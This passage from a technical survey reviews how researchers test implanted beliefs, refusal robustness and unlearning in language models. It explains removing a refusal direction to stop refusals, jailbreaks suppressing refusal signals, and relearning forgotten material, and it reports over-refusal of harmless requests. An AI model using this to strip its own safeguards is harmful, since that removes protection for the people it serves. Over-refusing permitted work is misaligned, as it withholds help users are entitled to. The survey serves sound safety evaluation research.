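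Training on synthetic documents worked best overall, but less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs. In one reply, the model noted that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

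### What activations add about belief

The prompting results show that a truth probe alone can't establish deep belief. A persuasive prompt made the model represent the false fact as true and the real one as false, but the model abandoned the belief when challenged. The standard probe seems to measure what the model treats as true in the current context, which can change with the context.

Failing the adversarial probe doesn't prove disbelief either. Slocum and colleagues examined one such probe and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how ordinary a text seems. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words that express surprise, so the probe may have detected their style. Passing is more informative, because it means this search found no single direction that separated the implanted fact from true ones. All the implanted facts about events after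 the training cutoff passed, as did three of the five about earlier events.

A year later, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any fact in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on invented documents about many facts, putting the relevant fact before each document, then tested it on new facts. They counted a reply as belief only if it relied on the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

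They used the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly the activations pointed to words such as "false" and "incorrect". The original model showed a strong signal for false facts in the prompt, while the trained model showed much the same signal for them as for true facts. When challenged, however, the trained model abandoned the false facts more often than models trained on documents about a single fact did. As in the earlier study, a model could represent a fact from the prompt as true without firmly believing it.

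Fine-tuning on documents can also make a model worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether people, places and things were real or fictional, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Models trained on documents about a single fact lost much of this ability, while the model trained on many facts kept most of it. Someone testing an implanted belief should therefore also check that the model still rejects falsehoods it was never taught, which needs only log-probabilities or repeated queries. On the internal test, however, the single-fact models still registered other false facts as false.

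The case for looking at activations is strongest when training has targeted the behavioural test itself. Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to reward replies and written reasoning that relied on the fact without citing the prompt. The model cited the prompt less afterwards, but it might only have learned to stop mentioning it. The lens still showed little sign that the model registered the facts as false, which is some evidence against that explanation.

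*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a model holds an implanted belief is essentially the same problem as checking whether it holds any other belief. The problem is hardest for facts about the model's own situation, such as whether someone is testing it. Sutradhar and Roger measured only behaviour for these facts and don't claim that the model believed them.

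## Robustness: how many internal routes support a refusal

A trained behaviour is robust if it survives unusual inputs, or damage to some of the model's internal components, while the weights stay fixed. Researchers have studied robustness most closely for refusal, because they can switch refusal off in many chat models with one simple internal operation.

Models that refuse equally often can still differ in how much damage it takes to stop them from refusing. Suppose three models each refuse when a score exceeds 2, and two internal signals, s and t, add to that score on harmful prompts.

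| Model | From s | From t | Intact score | Score without s | Score without t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One route | 4 | 0 | 4, refuses | 0, answers | 4, refuses |
| Both signals needed | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3, refuses | 1.5, answers | 1.5, answers |
| Either signal enough | 3 | 3 | 6, refuses | 3, refuses | 3, refuses |

Only the last model has a backup. The model that needs both signals is the most fragile of the three, since losing either one stops it from refusing. A researcher who only counted the signals active during a refusal could not tell these two models apart.

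### Finding and removing a refusal direction

The standard method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtracted the average activations:

r = mean of h over harmful requests − mean of h over harmless requests

Here h is the residual stream at one layer, taken at one of the tokens that the chat format adds after the request. Each combination of layer and token gives a candidate direction. The researchers kept the candidate that best stopped refusals when they removed it and best caused refusals when they added it, as long as it had little effect on other behaviour.

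To remove the direction, they replaced h with

h′ = h − (h · r̂)r̂

at every layer and token, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If h is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4). To add the direction, they added r at a single layer.

They tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

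Removing a feature at every layer does more damage than deleting it once. The imaginary model D kept refusing after it lost its harmfulness feature because it had already made a copy. If an engineer removes the feature from the start, D has nothing to copy, so it answers. A model may therefore stop refusing in this test even if it normally has several copies of the signal in later layers. If it keeps refusing, it must have a route that doesn't use the removed direction.

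The result can also depend on the system prompt. With its refusal direction removed, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests without a system prompt, but to only 4.4% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. Some models may have a second route to refusal that works only when the prompt contains safety instructions.

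A direction can distinguish refusals from other replies without having much influence on whether the model refuses. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared several ways to find a refusal direction. One probe separated refusals from other replies as well as any other method, yet its direction had the least effect when the researcher intervened on it.

### An audit of five chat models

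He and colleagues applied their theory of certificates to refusal. For each model, they preregistered the claim that removing some direction would give the model a more than 90% chance of not refusing a harmful request. They took candidate directions from every layer except the last and from the last five tokens of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of requests refused, out of 572 harmful and 1,000 harmless ones.

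| Model | Harmful requests: intact | Harmful requests: direction removed | Harmless requests: intact | Harmless requests: direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 64.7 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 90.6 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 97.9 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 80.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.3 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 99.8 |

Certifying each removal claim took only 120 to 200 live queries, but choosing the candidate directions had already taken about 4,000 to 5,900 replies per model. Two other models, from the SmolLM2 family, refused only 6% and 48% of the harmful requests before any removal, so the removal tests revealed little about them. No candidate direction made either model refuse even half of the harmless requests.

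For the five models in the table, the audit is strong evidence against a backup route that would still produce a recognisable refusal. It does not show that each model has only one direction that controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal.

He and colleagues, however, counted a reply as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained one of 23 phrases such as "I cannot", so a refusal in unusual words would count as an answer, as would nonsense. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that removing the first attention layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B eliminated refusal phrases only because the model began to write gibberish. Arditi and colleagues also used a classifier to check for harmful replies and found that removal did elicit them, so gibberish is unlikely to explain most of the audit's result.

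Removing the refusal direction can also affect behavior other than refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) gave models 10,800 decisions that contained nothing to refuse, and the original models refused none of them. Removing the direction still changed how optimistic and confident the models sounded, with confidence rising in one model family and falling in another.

### Robust to one kind of damage and not another

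A refusal can survive the loss of any one component and still depend on one direction. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* removed each of the 336 attention heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, and refusal survived every time. In the audit, removing one direction from a model of the same name and size almost eliminated refusals. This could be because many heads write to the same direction, so removing any one of them has little effect.

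The two studies don't fully agree, though. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* also found the refusal signal spread across several directions, but its attempts to steer with a single direction failed. He et al. succeeded, perhaps because they searched a large set of candidates for one that worked.

The models rank differently again when their MLPs are damaged. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) removed the 0.1% of MLP activations most associated with refusal from eight chat models. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 34% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 90% to 58% in Qwen2.5-3B, and from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-3B was the most robust of the eight to this kind of damage, yet in the audit, removing one direction eliminated all its refusals. The two studies used different requests, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so a claim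 that a model is robust should specify the kind of damage.

### Directions that differ only when removed

Models refuse for many reasons besides harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions, of tasks the model can't do and of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The directions differed clearly, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 in Gemma-2-9B.

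The researchers got similar refusal rates when they added each of these directions. They used prompts that ought to be refused, half of which the models had originally refused. Each of the 11 directions raised Gemma's rate on these prompts to between 92% and 100%, but the style of refusal varied with the direction. For instance, the direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that the model was not human.

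This similarity comes partly from the method. The researchers looked for a steering strength that gave at least 90% refusals, and at the chosen strength Gemma also refused at least 93% of harmless prompts. Rates so close to 100% leave little room for differences. One direction, the one from incomplete questions, fell short in the other models. With it, the refusal rate reached only 65% in Llama-3-8B and stayed at the original 50% in Qwen-7B.

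Removing the directions had much more varied effects. The table shows the percentage of previously refused prompts that each model no longer refused.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Tasks the model can't do | 0.9 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

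Adding the general safety direction was enough to cause refusals in all three models, but removing it left most refusals on this broad test in place, so those refusals didn't depend on it. Removing the mixed direction stopped most refusals, which suggests a large shared component. One failed removal is therefore weak evidence of a backup route, because the researcher may have removed the wrong direction.

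Signals that look separate may also feed into the same later step. In Gemma-2-9B, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found one component that produces warnings about dangerous content and another that produces deflections. The deflection component affects refusals from layer 9, and the warning component from layer 20. They could belong to two complete circuits or be two detectors that feed the same refusal step. In the second case, a refusal might survive the loss of either detector but not damage to the step they share.

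### Refusal trained by three methods

Unlike these studies, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) varied how the models learned to refuse. It used three pretrained models and three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), SFT on replies that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer on two tests, and the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused.

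| Model | Method | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | Reasoning SFT | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | Reasoning SFT | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | Reasoning SFT | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
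| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning SFT. In Llama and Qwen, the SFT and ORPO directions were strongest in the middle-to-late layers and then weakened, while the reasoning SFT direction strengthened gradually through the network.

To find the circuits, Nguyen and colleagues replaced activations on harmful prompts with those from harmless ones and measured how far this moved the logits from refusal towards compliance. In Llama, one attention head had the strongest effect after SFT, and it worked against refusal. After reasoning SFT, the MLP in layer 31 dominated, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread the effect fairly evenly over all the tested components, while reasoning SFT concentrated it in a few MLPs. MLPs mattered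 most in Qwen under every method.

The models in these results behaved differently, so the results don't show that models with the same behaviour refuse by different mechanisms. The closest pair, Qwen after SFT and Qwen after reasoning SFT, scored 35.3% and 36.6% on WildJailbreak, but Qwen refused 62.4% of the harmless requests after SFT, compared with 24.0% after reasoning SFT. A customer could detect that difference with a few dozen prompts.

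The training conditions also differed. ORPO used 11,179 preference examples, while the other methods used 20,000 prompts, most of them harmless. Qwen had its reasoning mode on for reasoning SFT and off for the other methods. A model that reasons first doesn't start its reply with a refusal, so a direction measured just before the reply may partly reflect the start of the reasoning. Without repeated runs of each method, ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the differences.

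Nguyen and colleagues call the evenly spread circuit in Gemma redundant, but their measure can't show that. It gives a component's effect as a share of the total change in the logits. In the imaginary models at the start of this section, removing s halves the score in the model that needs both signals (from 3 to 1.5) and in the model where either is enough (from 6 to 3). The measure would be 0.5 for both, although only the second keeps refusing. To tell them apart, researchers have to check whether the model still refuses.

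### Varied openings and stable rank

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compares models whose behaviour matches more closely. It examines whether refusals are easier to remove when they begin with stock phrases.

The main measure is stable rank. Take a matrix M with one row per harmful prompt, where each row is the activation on that prompt minus the average activation on harmless prompts. Then

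sr(M) = (sum of the squared singular values of M) / (largest squared singular value)

Stable rank measures how evenly the activations spread over several directions. It is 1 if every row points the same way. If the rows are equally long and split evenly between two perpendicular directions, it is 2. If nine tenths of them lie along one of the two, it is about 1.1.

Starting refusals the same way should keep the number of internal routes low. Supervised training pushes the final activation partly toward the output vector of the reply's first token, so if every refusal starts with "I", every example pushes in that same direction. The stable rank of the matrix of target first tokens is exactly 1/f, where f is the share of examples with the most common first token. It is 16 for 16 equally common first tokens and 1 if every refusal starts with the same token.

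To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B-Instruct to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. For each version, Labunets took the earliest checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions, so the refusal rates were close. Versions with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and removing one direction reduced their refusals by less.

This is good evidence that models with similar refusal rates can differ in robustness, but weaker evidence that stable rank explains the difference. It comes from one small model and five training sets. The versions needed different amounts of training to reach 60%, and in the two that Labunets tracked over time, removal had its largest effect in a narrow window of training. Labunets also computed each direction from the same prompts used to test its removal, which makes removal look more effective.

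Another result in the paper counts against stable rank as a general explanation. The published OLMo checkpoints from the supervised, DPO and reinforcement learning stages each refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals much less at the supervised stage than at the two later ones, but stable rank was largely the same at all three, so it does not explain why the later refusals were easier to remove.

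### Training a model to keep a backup

Instead of hoping for a backup, Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained models to have one. Their method repeats three steps ten times:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction, and all those found earlier, from the activations on harmful prompts.
3. Train the model to refuse those prompts anyway, while keeping its replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

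For comparison, they trained another version of Llama-3-8B in which step 2 removed only the latest direction, so the model could go back to using earlier ones. In both versions, five of the ten directions caused enough refusals when added to cut compliance with harmless requests below 80%. But when Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions at once, harmful answers rose from 0% to 97% in the comparison version and to only 1% in the version trained with the full method. A test that only added directions would have made the two versions look much more alike than they were.

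The 1% result shows that the model had at least one effective route outside the ten directions, but not that each of the ten is a backup. To show that, the researchers would have to leave one direction in place and disable everything else. Directions six to ten were barely active on harmful prompts, and Coalson and Hong suggest that by then the model was refusing by nonlinear means that their search for directions couldn't find.

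A backup direction can matter even when attackers can't edit the model's activations, because prompts can weaken a direction too. Coalson and Hong tried six published jailbreak methods, which word or disguise a request to get past refusals. In ordinary chat models, all six reduced activity along the refusal direction, by up to 83%. In the retrained Llama, different methods weakened different directions, and none suppressed them all. The six methods' average success rate fell from 10.9% to 0.5%, but compliance with harmless requests that sound alarming also fell, from 98% to 92%.

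### What tests from outside can refute

A customer of a fine-tuning service needs only one harmful answer to refute a claim that a model refuses every harmful request of a certain kind, in any language or disguise. The customer can also show that one model resists a given set of disguised requests better than another, and that it does so only by also refusing harmless requests. Nguyen and colleagues' models differed enough for such tests to expose many of their weaknesses.

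Claims that a model has backup routes to refusal are harder to check with jailbreak tests. Across five models, an average of 1.6% of jailbreak attempts succeeded with Coalson and Hong's method, compared with 2.1% with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. The difference was not statistically significant. These rates don't show which models would still refuse after losing a refusal direction. A successful jailbreak also doesn't prove that a model has only one route, since the prompt may have weakened several at once.

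Researchers with access to a model's activations can refute a claim of redundancy much more easily than they can establish one. To refute it, they need to find only one direction whose removal stops the refusals while the replies remain coherent. To establish it, they would have to show that no direction has this effect, but they can test only a finite number. The retrained Llama kept refusing after the removal of ten directions, but removing an eleventh might still stop the refusals. To make a sound claim, researchers would therefore need to report what they removed, how they chose it and how often the model still refused.

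## Reversibility: hidden abilities and removed abilities

Robustness tests leave a model's weights unchanged, whereas reversibility concerns what happens when someone trains the model again. If a company trains a model to stop answering questions about cyberattacks, a customer of a fine-tuning service can test directly how much further training would bring the answers back. It is harder to work out what the result implies about the mechanism.

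Much of the evidence comes from machine unlearning, the attempt to remove particular facts or abilities from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

### Suppression and deletion

*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines deletion as removing the forgotten material's representations from every layer. In suppression, the middle layers still represent the material, but the output no longer shows it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a level between the two, where the representations are weaker and partial recovery may still be possible.

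These definitions refer to activations, so someone who can only fine-tune the model needs a definition based on training. An ability is suppressed if the model regains it with much less training than a model that never had it would need. If both models need about the same amount, the result is consistent with deletion. The two kinds of definition can disagree, since a model might keep an internal trace of some material that doesn't help it relearn anything.

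### A relearning test and its controls

The basic test is to fine-tune the model briefly on the forgotten material and see how fast the ability returns. But this training also teaches the material again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes this objection and recommends that tests add as little new information to the model as possible.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a good solution, which is to test facts that the retraining leaves out:

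1. Divide the facts into two sets, T and V, that have as little information in common as possible.
2. Make the model forget both sets.
3. Fine-tune it on T only.
4. Measure its accuracy on V.

They also give the original model the same training on T. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after this training, divided by the original model's. For facts the models had learned in pretraining, training on T restored accuracy on V to near its original level for every unlearning method they tested, so most of the information was still in the weights.

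The recovery rate needs one correction, because a model that never knew the facts would also get some answers right. Suppose that, after the same training, the unlearned model scores 50% on V, the original 60% and a model that never had the facts 25%, by guessing among four options. The unlearned model's recovery rate is 83%, but the ignorant model's would be 42%. A better measure is

(A_unlearned − A_never) / (A_original − A_never)

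where A is accuracy on V after training. Here it gives 25/35, or 71%.

Retraining a model that never had the ability also tests whether the retraining text gives away the answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned such models on the text that had restored forgotten material in unlearned models. These models gained nothing on any of the three datasets, so the unlearned models must have kept something that the text helped to bring back.

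The questions should also use new wording. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested unlearned models that closely matched a retrained model on the phrasings used in unlearning. On new phrasings of the same facts, the supposedly forgotten answers were roughly 17 times as probable as they would be if the model had never learned them (an average difference of 2.82 in natural logarithms).

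Testers need to give all the models the same amount of training, measured in updates or tokens. If they instead fix the number of passes through the data, a model trained on a larger dataset gets more updates. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies this problem in earlier work, which had concluded that text on the forgotten topic restores it best. The paper finds that text with the same sentence structure can restore forgotten facts even if it is about different people or things.

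Ideally, the models should also show the behaviour equally often before training. Suppose a model refuses with probability p, and a training step raises the log-odds of refusal by a small amount d. Then p rises by about p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.1, a model that starts at 50% gains 2.5 percentage points, while one that starts at 1% gains only 0.1. The first model seems to learn 25 times as fast, although the log-odds rose equally in both. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a general version of this formula for whole replies. In experiments on safety, sentiment and emergent misalignment, Huang, Chen and Dong found that a behaviour the model had learned and then lost returned faster than it had first appeared, even when they matched the starting levels.

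A customer can use the version from before fine-tuning as a control, but usually has no control for abilities from the developer's training. One substitute is to teach the same model invented facts of the same kind and difficulty as the forgotten ones. If it learns the invented facts at a normal speed but relearns the forgotten ones much faster, it probably kept some information about them. If it learns both slowly, the tester may have chosen bad training settings, or the model may be hard to train in general.

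### Image classifiers restored from 0% accuracy

Jang and colleagues tested for suppression without retraining. They made an image classifier forget one class, such as birds, then tried to restore that class by changing activations while the model ran.

They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once. They picked out the features most specific to the forgotten class, and checked them by deleting them from the original model. Accuracy on that class fell by more than 80 percentage points, while accuracy on the other classes changed by less than one. They then ran the same image through the original and unlearned models and changed each of these features in the unlearned model to

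ĥ = h_unlearned + α(h_original − h_unlearned)

with α set to 10.

The researchers applied this to 12 unlearning methods on two sets of images. With eight methods, accuracy on the forgotten class rose above 80% in at least one of the three layers tested, on both sets. With two methods that had cut accuracy on birds to 0%, it returned to 100% in every layer. Even for a pretrained model that the researchers retrained without the forgotten class, accuracy rose from 0% to more than 95%. Accuracy stayed at 0% throughout with only one method, which resets some of the model's layers.

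This is weaker evidence of suppression than it appears, because the formula uses information from the original model. Suppose a feature had a value of 1 in the original model. The formula leaves it unchanged if the unlearned model also has it at 1, but sets it to 10 if the unlearned model has lost it completely. The test therefore intervenes most strongly where the unlearned model has lost the most. A success shows that the later layers can still turn these features into the right answer when someone supplies them, but not that the unlearned model still produces them itself.

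The result for the retrained model fits this interpretation. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model kept features from pretraining, which is plausible because pretraining covered a very large set of images. But a model never trained on the class might also give the right answer when its features are set to ten times their normal strength, and the study did not include such a model as a control. Similarly, the method that resets layers may have stopped the model from using the old features without deleting them from earlier layers.

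### A secret that returned in one to three steps

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a tiny transformer with about 800,000 parameters to recite a secret sentence. They edited different parts of the model to stop it from reciting the sentence, then ran a relearning test, training it on the secret again until the probability of recitation passed 90%.

| Part edited | Training steps until the secret returned |
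|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Attention value matrices | 1 |
| MLP | 3 |
| Value matrices and MLP | 3 |
| Embedding | 2 |

Rupa and Andy may be right that a secret that returns in one step was never removed, but this test doesn't establish it. The unedited model could already recite the secret and still took two steps, so differences of a step or two mean little. More importantly, the test doesn't include a model that never learned the secret. A small network trained on a single sentence might learn it in a few steps even if it had never seen it before.

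Their second test does have this control, and they found no sign that the secret remained. They trained the edited model for 50 steps on background text that didn't contain the secret, and the probability of reciting it stayed below 0.3%, compared with below 1.6% for a model that started from random weights. Only training on the secret itself reversed the edit.

### Why slow return is weaker evidence

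If a model regains an ability much faster than a comparable model learns it for the first time, something useful must have survived. What survived may be a complete circuit, as in Jain and colleagues' reverse fine-tuning experiments, or just some features that make the ability easier to rebuild.

Slow return has more possible causes. The ability may be gone, the tester may have used a bad learning rate or the wrong prompt format, or the earlier training may have made the model hard to train. The two-weight model f(x) = uvx showed that models with identical outputs can learn at very different speeds. A developer can also deliberately train a model to relearn slowly, as *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) does with image classifiers.

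The clearest example of resistance is a method that starts during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models from scratch on educational web pages, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model assign lower probability to some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each finished model on medical papers until it predicted new medical papers as well as a model trained on all the text.

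They trained some comparison models with only the filtering and others with individual medical words hidden. They also applied RMU to the filtered models. RMU is a common unlearning method that pushes activations on the forbidden topic towards a random vector. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed.

| Parameters | Documents filtered | Filtered, then RMU | Words hidden | DETER |
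|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Each model's result comes from the learning rate and schedule that needed the fewest tokens, so bad settings are unlikely to explain the difference. At the largest size, DETER multiplied the training needed by about 20 with almost no effect on how well the model predicted general text. It did somewhat more damage to biology, the most closely related subject that was meant to be kept.

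Deletion alone can't explain this. A model that had only lost its medical knowledge should learn medicine about as quickly as the filtered model, which never saw the medical documents, but the DETER model was 20 times slower. The filtered model probably picked up a little medicine from the remaining text, but it is a reasonable control. Some of the extra training may have gone into undoing damage, since the DETER model started out much worse at medical questions than the filtered one. The resistance is still small in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used to pretrain the largest model.

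Models unlearned with the same methods can also relearn slowly on one dataset and quickly on another. *UNO* (2025) retrained image generators for 50 steps on 20 examples of what they had forgotten, and compared them with generators that had never seen that material. Every unlearned model relearned less than the control on handwritten digits but more than the control on celebrity faces.

Comparing an unlearning method only with other unlearning methods can be misleading. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method whose models relearned the forgotten data more slowly than models from several older methods, but still faster than a model retrained without that data. Without the retrained model for comparison, readers could easily have mistaken the slow relearning for deletion.

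### Realignment after 40 examples

Relearning tests can also go wrong when they measure a general tendency, such as whether a model gives harmful advice. *An Emergent Mirage* trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The first round made the model misbehave on unrelated questions. About 40 safe examples reversed most of this misbehavior, and the second round of risky advice had little effect.

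In the original experiment, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers repeated it with answers of similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the risky advice could make the model misbehave again. The original results alone therefore don't show that the model's good behaviour had been there all along, or that restoring it had made the model resistant to further bad advice.

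The researchers don't explain why length mattered so much. Long answers may have quickly changed the model's style and, with it, the score. The study counted a reply as misaligned only if another language model rated it both harmful and fairly coherent, so a harmful reply that became less coherent would have looked like an improvement. The experiment shows that the retraining data need to match the original data in length and format, but it covered one starting model and mainly one dataset, so it doesn't establish that length explains fast realignment elsewhere.

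The result is also compatible with successful realignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained three models on 12 kinds of misaligned data and then on 12 kinds of aligned data, in every combination. Misalignment was low after training on most kinds of aligned data, whether or not they resembled the misaligned data. This is good evidence that realignment usually works, but a measurement taken at the end of training can't show how quickly it happened.

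A model that behaves well again may not have returned to its earlier state. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of misalignment and realignment, using the same data for both steps but swapping the preferred and rejected replies. With each round, the model was less unsafe after misalignment and more unsafe after realignment than in the round before, until both scores levelled off. If each step had undone the one before, the scores would have stayed the same from round to round.

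### A behaviour built to be switched off

Anyone who has the weights from before fine-tuning can reverse it completely by restoring them. Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, tried the harder task of making a fine-tuned behaviour reversible through the model's input, with no further change to its weights.

They began with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and subtracted the starting weights from the result to get the weight change ΔW. They then confined the behaviour to part of that change. Each weight matrix became

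W = W_start + M ⊙ ΔW

where M contains only ones and zeros and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The entry in row j and column k of M is the product of a switch for the row and a switch for the column, so turning off one switch restores a whole row or column to its starting values. Further training adjusted the switches and ΔW together. It turned off as many switches as it could while keeping the loss on the fine-tuning task below a set limit. Lin and colleagues call the part that remains a carrier.

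Twenty vectors, placed in front of the prompt, were trained to switch the behaviour off. These vectors take the place of word embeddings but needn't correspond to real words. Training pushed the carrier's activations and output probabilities towards those of the starting model.

The experiment covered four chat models and three behaviours: answering everything with "I don't know", refusing harmful requests and writing like Shakespeare. The models with carriers for the first behaviour answered "I don't know" at least 97.5% of the time, but at most 1% of the time with the added vectors. The table shows the models' refusal rates on the safety test, in per cent.

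| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tune | Carrier | Carrier with added vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.0 | 94.0 | 88.5 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 47.5 | 100 | 96.5 | 56.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5 | 100 | 97.5 | 69.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 76.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 74.5 |

The reversal was nearly complete in Qwen and Vicuna but clearly partial in Mistral. The Shakespeare style was harder to confine. In every model, it needed a larger part of the weight change than the other behaviours did, and the carriers reproduced only some of it.

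Lin and colleagues also trained vectors in the same way for ordinary fine-tunes. In all six combinations of model and behaviour they compared, the ordinary fine-tune stayed further from the starting model than the carrier version did, measured by the KL divergence between output probabilities. The "I don't know" version of DeepSeek gives the cleanest comparison, because the carrier and the ordinary fine-tune behaved almost identically before the researchers added the vectors. Afterwards, the divergence from the starting model was 1.04 for the carrier and 4.15 for the ordinary fine-tune. The difference was much smaller for Mistral's refusals, at 1.28 for the carrier and 1.42 for the ordinary fine-tune.

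So an added input usually can't cancel ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because the change is spread over more of the network. Lin and colleagues didn't test whether ordinary fine-tunes are also hard to reverse by further training. A customer who can send only text can't add these vectors, and training them requires access to both models' activations.

### What activations add to a relearning curve

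A relearning curve shows how fast an ability returns, but not what was blocking it. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for what blocks recall in two models with 3 billion parameters. Six existing unlearning methods reduced the models' accuracy on facts about celebrities to 0%. Retraining the models on 30% of the forgotten facts raised accuracy on the rest to as much as 75.5%.

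They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to a forgotten answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. The product is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it works against it. Unlearning had strengthened the neurons that worked against the answer much more than it had weakened the neurons that supported it. The facts therefore seem to have remained in the model, suppressed by new inhibition.

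Gradients only estimate cause and effect, but the researchers also tested the idea by training with a penalty added to one unlearning method to stop inhibitors from growing. In Llama-3.2, accuracy on the facts left out of retraining then recovered to only 14.3%, compared with 54.8% without the penalty. This is fairly good evidence that the inhibitors caused much of the easy recovery.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give another reason why forgotten material returns quickly. They found the directions along which Llama-3.1-8B's activations varied most on the material it was supposed to forget. Unlearning mostly changed the activations along these few directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. Their simplified theory gives the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k as

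1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If cσₖ²T is 3, relearning reverses 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%.

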